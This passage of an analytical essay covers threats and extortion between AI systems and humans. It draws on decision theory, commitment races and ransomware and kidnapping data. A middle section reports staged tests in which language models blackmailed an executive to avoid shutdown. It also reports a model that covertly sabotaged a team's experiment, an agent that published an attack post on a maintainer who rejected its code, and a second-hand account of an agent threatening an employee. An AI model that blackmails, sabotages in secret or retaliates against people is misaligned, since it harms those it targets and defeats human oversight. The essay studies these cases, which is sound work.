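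Private information is one reason threats get carried out, just as it is one reason for war in Fearon's account. If Alice can't tell which targets will give in, her best choice may be a threat that she will sometimes have to carry out. Being intelligent isn't enough to avoid this if the fact she needs is hidden from her.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of this kind are especially likely between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily interpret the systems, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Two AI systems might understand each other better, but the same problems could arise if their designs had little in common.

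Bob could try to solve the problem by showing Alice his code, so that she can see he will refuse. But she would also see what he cares about and how much he would give up to protect it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies agents that can disclose information conditionally. Bob's program might reveal his values only if Alice's program is bound to reveal hers and not to use the information against him. Under suitable conditions, agents with this ability can reach efficient outcomes, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A carried-out threat is almost never efficient, since both sides would have preferred that Alice not press the button.

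An agent can predict badly even when nothing is hidden. Alice may have studied an older version of Bob's system, or Bob may mistake a serious threat for a bluff because many earlier ones were. Both would regret the mistake afterwards, but if Alice could undo her commitment on discovering it, the commitment would not really bind her.

### Races to commit

The third explanation is that both sides may commit before either learns what the other has done. Suppose Alice binds herself to press the button unless Bob pays, while Bob binds himself never to pay. Either commitment might have worked if the other side had learned of it before committing, but together they guarantee that Alice presses the button.

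Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. He is describing agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever commitments others have already made. Whoever commits first therefore has an advantage, just as a driver in a game of chicken can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. The danger is that both drivers do this at once and crash.

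An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning or working out what the other will do, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent that thinks longer may choose more wisely, but it may also discover the other's commitment and feel compelled to accommodate it. Kokotajlo thinks this could push even very intelligent systems to commit while they still understand too little.

This can happen even if neither side is greedy. In his example, two AI systems each decide to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

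These standards might conflict when, for example, Alice and Bob have to divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they disagree. Alice values every dollar equally, but Bob has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution, the split with the largest product of gains, gives them 50 dollars each. The other solution gives Bob about 33 and Alice about 67, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could gain. If Bob will punish anyone who offers him less than 50, and Alice will punish anyone who asks her for more than 33, they will end up fighting, and both will believe they are resisting a bully.

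Kokotajlo considers the objection that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that AI systems may find it easier to commit, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about their reputations. He adds that people do fight and threaten each other brutally, especially where no authority can stop them. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

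One proposed solution is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that Alice and Bob could discover that their commitments were incompatible and withdraw them. But they would need to set up this rule before racing to commit, and each might then try to hold out longer than the other during the delay.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent system could avoid another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

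*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how programs that read each other can limit this kind of damage by renegotiating. If the original demands would lead to conflict, each program proposes an outcome that both sides prefer, and they accept it if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each does better by using such a program. The result guarantees only that neither side ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other. Conceding fully is a poor outcome for Bob, but much better than refusing and having Alice build the sheds.

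### Whether better prediction would prevent this

A more optimistic view is that all these failures come from ignorance, so sufficiently capable agents would avoid them. Nobody would build any sheds if Alice could predict Bob perfectly, because she would never threaten him when he was going to refuse. The same is true if Bob could predict Alice perfectly, because he would never refuse when she was going to press the button.

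This seems right for private information and ordinary misprediction. Better prediction should also make it easier to notice incompatible commitments in time, if both sides check for them before committing.

Baumann objects that even perfect prediction doesn't determine who gives way. Suppose Alice and Bob can read and simulate each other completely. Perhaps Alice foresees that Bob won't pay, so she never threatens him. But it is just as plausible at first glance that Bob foresees that Alice has committed to following through, so he pays. As long as each hopes the other will adapt, both have a reason to settle their policy early, and the race to commit first can begin again.

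An agent may not benefit from being the better predictor. Baumann mentions an argument that the worse predictor can have the advantage, because its opponent can see its commitments and has to plan around them. An AI system that could predict people perfectly might be unable to extort someone who would certainly refuse, since it would know the threat was pointless. But it would also know when a person's resolve was going to fail, and most people can't make themselves certain to refuse just because it would be useful.

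## Checking the reasoning against observed extortion

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs make threats much like Alice's, against something that matters to the victim but hardly matters to them. A kidnapper usually has no use for the hostage apart from the ransom, and a gang that locks a hospital's files doesn't need the files. AI models have also made such threats, so far mostly in staged tests.

If the reasoning so far is right, such threats should be most common where the harm is easy to inflict, and coercers should target things that the victim values far more than anyone else does. Coercers who expect to make more threats soon should also have some reason to keep their word.

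### Why gangs can live with refusals

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, and some now steal files without encrypting them. The backup company Veeam reports that data theft was part of the attackers' plan in 94% of incidents in 2025, and that about one victim in four paid.

Coveware, a Veeam-owned firm that helps victims respond to attacks, has some of the best figures on payment. Its clients paid less often in the second quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Of those whose data attackers had stolen but not encrypted, 15% paid. Coveware's rates for the third quarter of 2025 were 23% overall and 19% for theft alone, as TechRadar's *The end of ransomware* reported.

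A business that five customers in six turn away sounds hopeless, but the earlier formula suggests otherwise. Posting stolen files online costs a gang almost nothing, so c is close to zero, and once the gang has the files, even a small chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile. The real expense is breaking in, which the gang has to pay for whether or not the victim gives in. If we call that cost k, a gang that punishes every refusal gains on average when

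q × D > k + (1 − q) × c

Suppose a gang demands $150,000, the median payment among Coveware's cases that quarter, and 15% of victims pay. The gang makes a profit if each break-in costs it less than $22,500.

Some break-ins cost much less than that. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes the CL0P gang's first mass data-theft campaign, which targeted organisations using Accellion software. The attack method reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars and worked on more than 100 organisations, so it cost perhaps 3,000 dollars per victim. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of them paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. These are outsiders' estimates, but the campaign would still have made money even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

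A kidnapper has to seize a person, then hide, guard and feed them, perhaps for weeks, while the police search. This takes so much effort and risk that a kidnapper could hardly continue if three families in four refused to pay. An AI system that threatened to create suffering minds on its own computers would have nobody to capture and nothing to break into, so the effort behind each threat would be closer to CL0P's, or lower.

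### How gangs choose victims and prices

Gangs seem to look for victims who would be badly hurt. Coveware says the number of employees is a weak predictor of who gets extorted, and the sensitivity of the data and the victim's ability to recover matter more. The group Silent Ransom concentrated on law firms, threatening to publish their clients' confidential records. A few very large payments to the group helped raise the average payment in Coveware's data by 176% in one quarter, to about 1.9 million dollars, while the median fell by half.

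*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, also finds that 72% of victims in local and state government paid, compared with 32% of victims in retail. This fits Baumann's suggestion that coercers will seek out whoever they judge most vulnerable, although the survey doesn't show that the gangs knew in advance who would pay.

Demands are negotiable. In the same survey, 51% of the organisations that paid gave less than was first demanded. The median demand was 698,000 dollars, 65% lower than two years before, and the median payment was 769,000 dollars. The median payment could be higher than the median demand because the two figures describe different groups. Many organisations that received a demand never paid, and those that did pay had presumably received larger demands than most.

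The sources disagree widely, as this table shows. The Chainalysis figures come from tracing cryptocurrency payments and are quoted from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Source | Period | Share of victims that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Computing | 2025 | 28.8% | nearly $60,000 |
| Coveware | second quarter of 2026 | 15% where attackers only stole data | $150,000 across all cases |
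| Sophos | 2026 survey | 48% of those with encrypted data | $769,000 |

The highest median is about 13 times the lowest, but the sources cover different groups of victims. Large companies are more likely than a dentist's office to hire a response firm, and a survey reaches a different group from either. Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments*, a page by a company that rates security risks, warns that figures like these are not directly comparable. Trends within one source are therefore more informative than differences between sources.

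### Paying for a promise

Even so, victims of encryption seem more willing to pay than victims of theft. In Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, victims of theft alone paid less often than victims overall, so the other victims must have paid more often. Sophos finds that the share of encryption victims who pay has stayed near 50% for four years, while Coveware's figure for theft victims has dropped to a record low.

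Part of the explanation may be that a victim who pays for a decryption key can check whether it opens the files, while one who pays a thief to delete stolen files has to trust the thief to do it.

LockBit, one of the best-known ransomware gangs, took money from victims to delete their data and then kept the data. This came out in February 2024, when police forces from several countries took over its systems. Many lawyers and security consultants had been advising victims to pay. They reasoned that LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises, because future victims wouldn't pay a gang known to break them.

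This argument from reputation works only where others can see what the coercer did. If LockBit had published the files of a victim who had paid, everyone would have known, but nobody outside the gang could see whether it had deleted them. Repeat business may well have given LockBit a reason not to publish the files, but it gave the gang no reason to delete them.

The earlier condition for conceding, s > D / H, assumed that paying would end the matter. If there is a chance r that the harm will happen even after payment, Bob expects to lose D + r × H by paying and s × H by refusing. He does better to pay only if

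s − r > D / H

If Alice demands 1,000 dollars and threatens 10,000 dollars of harm, paying is worthwhile for Bob only if the chance of harm after a refusal (s) exceeds the chance after a payment (r) by more than ten percentage points. If Bob is 90% sure that Alice will press the button when he refuses, and 85% sure that she will press it even if he pays, he should keep his money. A coercer therefore has to convince its target that it will do harm after a refusal and that it won't after a payment. A reputation for ruthlessness helps with the first claim but may make the second harder to believe.

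The coercer may not even control whether the promise is kept. In June 2026, a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, including information about many of Klue's own customers. Someone reportedly paid the gang to delete the data. A separate criminal group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data, so the threat continued. Coveware adds that thieves now often take the same company's data more than once in a year, which makes any one promise of deletion worth less.

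Even victims who buy a key often get poor value. Veeam says that only 10% of the organisations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data, and that 69% of them reported more than one attack. The 69% figure doesn't show that paying attracts attackers, because an organisation with weak defences may be more likely both to pay and to be attacked again. Veeam also has a commercial interest in discouraging payment, because it sells backups, the main alternative.

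A threat to make digital minds suffer would have the same weakness as a threat to publish files. The coercer could agree to stop but keep copies of the minds and run them later where the target can't see. If AI systems reasoned like the ransomware victims of 2026, most of them might refuse the coercer's demands. Refusing would protect their resources, but it would prevent suffering only if coercers expected it and therefore didn't target them.

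### How often criminals follow through

It is much easier to find out how often victims pay than how often gangs carry out their threats. Many gangs run websites where they publish the files of victims who refused to pay, but these sites are also advertisements, and a gang has no reason to list the threats it dropped.

Extortionists can also fail to follow through for reasons unrelated to strategy. Coveware describes a case in which the attackers stopped answering for several weeks in January 2020, although groups using the same ransomware had previously been fairly predictable. When they came back, they said that a virus had made the whole team ill and that they could no longer negotiate or deliver anything. Coveware at first took this for a bad excuse. But it had evidence that the group was Chinese, and a few months later it concluded that the attackers had quite possibly been early COVID-19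 cases.

Kidnappers sometimes kill hostages when nobody pays. Islamic State killed the American journalist James Foley in 2014 after failing to get what it demanded. But the group wanted publicity and revenge as well as money, so the killing served some of its aims. A coercer indifferent to the harm would have had less reason to carry out the threat, though doing so would still have made its next threat more convincing.

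Laboratory evidence is also weak on this point, because people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game are reacting to what they see as bad treatment rather than trying to extort anyone.

### Whether refusing prevents later threats

The United States and the United Kingdom have long refused to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages, arguing that concessions lead to more kidnappings. This argument combines two claims, that giving in encourages kidnappers and that announcing a policy of not giving in discourages them.

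The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they granted concessions. Their statistical model allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to jump at certain dates, so that a general rise in terrorism wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the effect was 26% to 57%.

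Sandler sums this up as roughly one new kidnapping for every hostage freed through a concession. For Bob, meeting one more demand for 1,000 dollars would raise the threshold for paying Alice from 10% to 20%. Many threats would still exceed that threshold, especially when the harm is as bad as a death. But if every payment brought another demand, by the tenth payment he would have lost as much as the button could destroy.

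The effect may depend on the type of crime. In an earlier paper, *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) followed three kinds of hostage-taking over time and found that past concessions, violent endings and deaths affected each kind differently. Past concessions affected kidnappings most. All of this evidence is observational, so countries that pay may differ in some other way that explains the results, such as how many of their citizens work in dangerous places.

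The second claim has less support. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans* reviews 45 years of kidnappings. Earlier research had found little empirical evidence that the American policy deters kidnappings, and more recent research also casts doubt on its deterrent effect, although one study concludes that American ransom payments would have prompted more kidnappings.

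Both findings could be right. Kidnappers may grab whichever foreigner is within reach and learn the person's nationality later. They may expect a family or an employer to pay even if the government won't, or doubt that the government will keep refusing once the hostage is on television. A hostage can also bring publicity or a prisoner exchange. In each case, refusing would remove part of the reward for kidnapping without much changing whom the kidnappers choose.

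Ransomware provides a rougher test, with bigger changes in how many victims pay. Computing reports Chainalysis's estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The number of attacks that gangs claimed still rose by 50% in 2025, when it should have fallen if refusal deterred attackers quickly. The median payment rose by 368%, and the gangs' total income hardly changed.

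Taken at face value, these figures imply that carried-out or abandoned threats became much more common. For every 100 attacks in 2024, about 36 victims refused to pay. In 2025 there would have been 150 attacks and about 107 refusals, nearly three times as many. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a lower chance of payment can go together with more attempts when harm takes few resources to inflict. But gangs have an incentive to invent victims, and inventing more of them in 2025 would by itself have raised the number of attacks and lowered the payment rate.

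Gangs can also switch to threats that are harder to refuse. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports that Coveware expects them to go back to encrypting files, because stealing them no longer brings in enough money. Silent Ransom's interest in law firms looks like another adaptation. So refusing to pay for one kind of threat may push criminals towards other kinds for some time before it drives any of them out of business.

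None of this tests a firm, shared policy of refusal. Each victim decided separately whether to pay, and those that refused often did so because they had good backups. In Sophos's latest survey, 66% of victims with encrypted data restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year. A gang couldn't tell in advance which victims would be able to do this. One year is also a short time for people with few other ways of making a living to give up extortion.

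Criminals are an imperfect guide to AI systems. Police can arrest them or seize their servers, as happened to LockBit, and the harm criminals can threaten is limited by what is in the victim's files. A powerful AI system with its own territory might face neither limit. But two AI systems might be able to check each other's promises in ways that a hospital and a ransomware gang can't.

### The staged blackmail tests

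The best-known evidence about AI comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave language models access to a fictional company's email and let them act on their own. In the main blackmail scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could email him or anyone else, and many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

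According to VentureBeat, the researchers tested 16 models from all the major developers, and the highest blackmail rate was 96%. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own most capable model at the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached that rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each blackmailed the executive in 80% of runs.

The threat has much the same structure as Alice's. The model would have gained nothing from exposing the affair, and would have had no reason to mention it if the executive hadn't cared. Sending the messages would have taken almost no effort. The model also couldn't take what it wanted, because the shutdown was the executive's decision. This is one of the situations in which a threat makes sense when seizure doesn't.

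But the study measured only the first of Baumann's three steps, by counting how often models made a threat. No real person had the chance to refuse, so it provides no evidence about q. It also didn't test whether a model would have exposed the affair after a refusal, so it provides none about s. Revealing an affair also takes only one email. A model that would send it might not carry out a threat that required using large amounts of resources to do something terrible.

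Anthropic acknowledged that the experiments deliberately limited the model's choices, so that harmful action was almost the only way for it to reach its goal (Fortune, 2025). In an ordinary office, an assistant facing replacement could argue its case or write to someone more senior with some hope of success. The rates therefore describe how models behave when they have few other options, but don't measure how often a deployed model would be in that situation.

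The models may also have suspected that the scenario was fictional. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as a model playing along with an obvious fiction. It also means that a model can look safer than it is by recognising the test. However, the beliefs a model writes down may not drive its behaviour, so these percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

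### Why the models did it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation. The researchers considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, but came to think the main problem was that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, with no tasks in which the model used tools and acted on its own. In the blackmail test, the model seems to have treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and done what AI characters do in such stories.

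Several experiments support this. In a related test involving the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's intended values for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

The team also tried training directly on scenarios like those in the tests. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of them, to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations,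 in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate as much as the larger set did.

The model would have gained just as much from successful blackmail after each of these changes, yet the blackmail rate varied with the names, stories and reasons. So the tests are poor evidence that models threaten people because they have calculated that threats would benefit them, which is the assumption behind the argument about advanced AI systems. The tests do show that a model can make a well-aimed threat without that calculation, and that it can pick up the habit from human writing.

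### What newer models do

Anthropic's shorter *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning that none of them ever resorts to blackmail. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive than it sounds because, according to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test. The only other released model trained this way, the slightly older Sonnet 4.5, hardly ever blackmails anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

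Later models pose a different problem, because the test has been public since June 2025 and they may have read about it. In a small outside attempt to repeat the test, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason through ethical problems, ran the blackmail scenario 24 times on four models. The models refused, or ran out of space partway through what was clearly a refusal. The researchers had decided beforehand that if no model misbehaved under ordinary prompting, the result would not count as evidence about their method. They concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

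Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios and tried them on models from six developers. None of the four failures they describe is blackmail by the model itself. In the scenario most like a conflict, the model objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail because the team would restart it. It secretly replaced a file instead, so that the experiment would run but do nothing. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, though most sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

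Gemini didn't need to threaten anyone, because it could get its way by acting alone. The 2025 scenario left few options besides threats. This difference fits the earlier comparison between threats and seizure, but the researchers didn't set out to test that comparison, and they searched for scenarios that would produce interesting failures. Suspecting a test also made less difference to Gemini than to Claude Opus 4. Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

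In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. A model that would never threaten anyone for its own purposes could still be very effective at helping a person make threats.

All these tests end too early to check the reasoning about conflict between AI systems. A test of that reasoning would need two models bargaining over something both want, where one can threaten, the other can refuse, and the first would lose something by carrying out its threat. A 2026 experiment on surrogate goals studies threats from the target's side, by testing how language models respond to them.

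### Pressure from deployed agents

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model tools and wide permissions. As Willison (2026) recounts, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, turned the proposal down. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him and accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it from the discussion of its proposal.

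The post wasn't a threat in the sense used here, although Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, and he has compared it to blackmail. The agent did the harm first and didn't offer to take the post down if he accepted the code, so the post looks more like retaliation or public shaming. An attack can still work as a threat if it signals that more will follow, as when a coercer carries out part of its threat early, but the agent soon published an apology and made no further attacks.

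The pressure failed to get the code accepted, but it did some damage. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

The agent may not have acted alone. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator described sending only short messages, such as one telling the agent to respond for itself instead of asking. In one line of the statement, the operator writes that they did tell the agent what to say, though a "not" may be missing. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent. The code, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, which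 suggests the agent was acting autonomously.

In its instructions, the operator told the agent that it was a programming god and shouldn't back down, but also told it not to be an asshole, and didn't mention attacking people. As with the blackmail tests, a character suggested by the text the agent was given may explain its behaviour better than any plan to gain by it. The incident also shows that retaliation could be a weak deterrent. Shambaugh had nobody to retaliate against because he couldn't identify the operator, who kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

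There is one report of a deployed agent making a real threat. Bellan (2026), in *Rogue agents and shadow AI*, quotes Barmak Meftah, a partner at a cybersecurity investment firm. He said that when an employee tried to stop an AI agent from doing what it was trained to do, the agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails and threatened to forward them to the board of directors.

If this happened, it would be extortion by an AI system outside a test. The agent made a demand and threatened a harm that it had no interest in itself but that the victim cared about a great deal. But Meftah was telling a story about someone else, he named neither the company nor the model, and his firm invests in businesses that sell protection against such agents. The details also closely resemble Anthropic's well-known scenario. The story is only a rumour without the emails or a record of what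 the agent did.

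## Choosing how to respond to threats

The harm threats cause depends on how many coercers make, how many they carry out, and how bad each carried-out threat is. Bob can try to reduce any of these, but reducing one may increase another. If he always gives in, Alice rarely has a reason to build a shed, but he will probably receive many more threats.

### Refusing threats but accepting trades

Bob's simplest policy is to refuse every threat and accept any trade that benefits him. A coercer who is sure Bob will stick to this policy gains nothing by threatening him. If Bob announces the policy, it becomes easier to keep, because he would then lose credibility by giving in. Refusal also looks better when several coercers try to outdo each other with ever larger threats, which Baumann calls a threat auction in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Bob can't give in to all of them, so giving in to one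 does little to protect him.

Once Alice has made a threat that Bob fully believes, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he judges an act only by what it causes, so he pays.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that following causal decision theory makes an agent easy to exploit. In its example, a researcher obtains the code of an AI system that trades on the stock market, and can predict perfectly what the system will do. The researcher has a virus that would cost both of them at least 150 million dollars. Once the researcher releases it, the system can stop it only by paying 100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if the system is going to pay. A system that follows causal decision theory would pay, since losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. The researcher would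 therefore release the virus against that system, but not against one that would refuse to pay.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) offers a general theory that makes sense of such refusals. An agent following it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, including how others' predictions of it would change. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one, and can expect about $11,000. A functional decision theorist takes only the closed box and can expect $990,000. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse to pay, because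 if his way of deciding led him to pay, Alice would have foreseen it.

Causal decision theorists reply that the prediction is already in the past, so leaving the second box behind gives up 1,000 dollars for nothing. The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because both theories recommend that Bob commit to refusing if he can do so before Alice studies him.

They disagree when the coercer's information is older than the commitment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* supposes that the researcher stole the system's original code, and that the system can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal system sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because the researcher is studying the old code, which the system can no longer affect. If the old code would pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway. The system might even spend money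 to avoid becoming one that refuses.

Refusal is often riskier than in the virus example, where the researcher predicts perfectly and would lose a fortune if the threat failed. A coercer with little to lose may threaten Bob even if he will probably refuse.

### Telling threats from offers

Bob can't refuse everything that resembles a threat. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, point out that a barista refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. They imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Insisting on $80 seems close to blackmail, while asking for $50 seems reasonable, but it is hard to say where one turns into the other.

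Commenters on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin, suggest asking whether the other party would act the same way if it couldn't influence anyone. A bank that repossesses a house gets the house, so homeowners who treat this as an empty threat and stop paying their mortgage will fare badly. Alice gets nothing from a shed, so Bob should refuse her.

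This test has the same difficulty as the baseline problem because it depends on the coercer's motives. Alice could change herself so that she enjoyed building sheds. Samin answers that it would still be a threat if she had changed in order to influence people like Bob. But Bob would then have to find out how Alice came to enjoy it. If he fails to recognize a threat, he rewards it, and if he sees a threat where there is none, he loses a trade or his house.

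### Coercers who commit first

Samin applies the same rule to coercers who have already committed themselves. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has rolled onto the road by itself. But if people push boulders onto roads because drivers swerve, swerving encourages them to push more. So Bob should ignore any commitment that someone made to get him to give in, no matter when he learns about it. Baumann similarly suggests that an agent might ignore all evidence that a threat is credible if it uses an updateless decision theory, which picks a policy as if the agent hadn't yet learned anything about its situation.

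A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk objects that Alice has the same reason to ignore Bob's commitments as he has to ignore hers. Baumann made a similar argument about agents that can predict each other perfectly. The commenter accepts that some factors might favour targets, such as their ability to cooperate with each other, but thinks others might favour coercers.

The most serious gap in the decision-theoretic case for refusal seems to be that it explains why Bob should refuse if Alice predicts him and adjusts her behaviour, but not why she should be the one to adjust.

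### Coercers who guess wrong

Suppose Bob always refuses, and nearly every coercer knows this and leaves him alone. A few misjudge him, threaten him and follow through. If e is the share of potential coercers who do this, refusing costs Bob e × H per potential coercer on average. If he always paid, and all of them therefore threatened him, it would cost him D each time. Refusing is the better policy only if

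e < D / H

If the demand is 1,000 dollars and the threatened harm is 10,000 dollars, Bob can tolerate up to 10% of potential coercers mispredicting him. If he would give up a million dollars to prevent the threatened suffering, he can tolerate only 0.1% mispredicting him for the same demand. So the worse the harm, the more the case for refusal depends on coercers predicting him accurately.

Refusal can greatly reduce the number of threats, but it doesn't make the remaining ones less harmful, and it guarantees that none of them will succeed. A target that intends to refuse should therefore make its policy as easy to verify as possible.

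### Refusing only some of the time

Bob may be able to give in occasionally without making threats profitable. Samin credits the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explained it with the ultimatum game. Suppose a fair split of 10 dollars is 5 each, and someone offers Bob 4. If Bob accepts with probability slightly less than 5/6, the proposer, who would keep 6 dollars, gets slightly less on average than the 5 dollars from a fair split. Bob still gets his 4 dollars most of the time. If the offer is 1 dollar, he accepts with probability slightly less than 5/9.

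The same method works for threats. Alice breaks even if one third of her targets give in. If Bob chooses at random and pays slightly less than a third of the time, she loses money on average by threatening him. If she misjudges him and threatens him anyway, there is nearly a one in three chance that he pays and she doesn't build the shed.

The safe rate depends on how much it costs the threatener to carry out her threat. In this table, she demands $1,000 each time and punishes every refusal.

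| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | Rate of paying at which she breaks even | Threats Bob must refuse out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 71% | 29 |
| 500 | 33% | 67 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 96 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100 |

Samin's second example is a game of chicken in which a crash is so bad for both drivers that Bob can swerve 97% of the time and still make refusing to swerve unprofitable for the other driver. Threats to create digital suffering, by contrast, could take so few resources to carry out that Bob could safely give in only very rarely, making partial refusal almost the same as total refusal.

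The method also assumes that Alice isn't bluffing. If she is, and Bob pays 33% of the time, she gains an average of $330 per threat. Samin advises refusing outright if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

Coercers may also try again after a refusal. One reader describes a proposer who demands 9 of 10 dollars and offers an even split if Bob refuses. If Bob accepts the first demand half the time, the proposer averages 7 dollars. Bob could refuse to consider any later offers, but he would then miss good ones made for honest reasons, such as the other side learning something new.

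Finally, Bob has to let chance decide his response even when the harm is terrible. Another reader asks how anyone could announce such a policy in practice without being accused of gambling with lives. An AI system might keep to the policy more easily than a government would, though the people it acted for might still object.

### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

In Nash's theory, Alice can extract $4,750 because the parties split the gain from avoiding her threat. If advanced AI systems agreed to bargain by a different rule, they might have less reason to develop threats.

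One proposal from 2022 is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. Its simplest case has two players who can pay each other and who measure every outcome in money. The calculation uses two versions of their negotiation, with a different player moving first in each. Without payment, the second player would respond by doing whatever was best for itself, but the first can pay it just enough to do what is best for the two of them together. The first player gets the most it could extract this way, and the second gets the rest of the largest total they could achieve. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets in the two versions.

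In the original example, Alice and Bob can have at most 20,000 dollars between them. If Alice moves first and doesn't press her button, she has to leave Bob the 10,000 he already has, so she gets 10,000. If she presses it, she doesn't have to leave Bob anything, but only her own 9,500 dollars remain. If Bob moves first, he has to leave Alice the 10,000 she can have by doing nothing. Alice ends up with 10,000 dollars whoever moves first, so the button is worthless as a threat, and it would be even if pressing it cost her nothing.

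If she enjoys ruining people, and pressing it would really be worth 100 dollars to her, the rule has Bob pay her exactly 100 dollars. That amount compensates her for not pressing it and doesn't depend on how much pressing it would hurt Bob.

The ROSE value rewards some threats. Suppose Bob can plant either wheat, worth 100 dollars to him and nothing to Alice, or barley, worth 30 dollars to him and 60 to her. The ROSE value lets him plant wheat and keep all 100 dollars. If Alice invents a device that destroys wheat but spares barley, her share rises to 30 dollars and his falls to 70. She would get no more than 30 dollars if the device also burned down his house whenever he planted wheat. So the rule may give her a reason to make threats, but not to make them more harmful.

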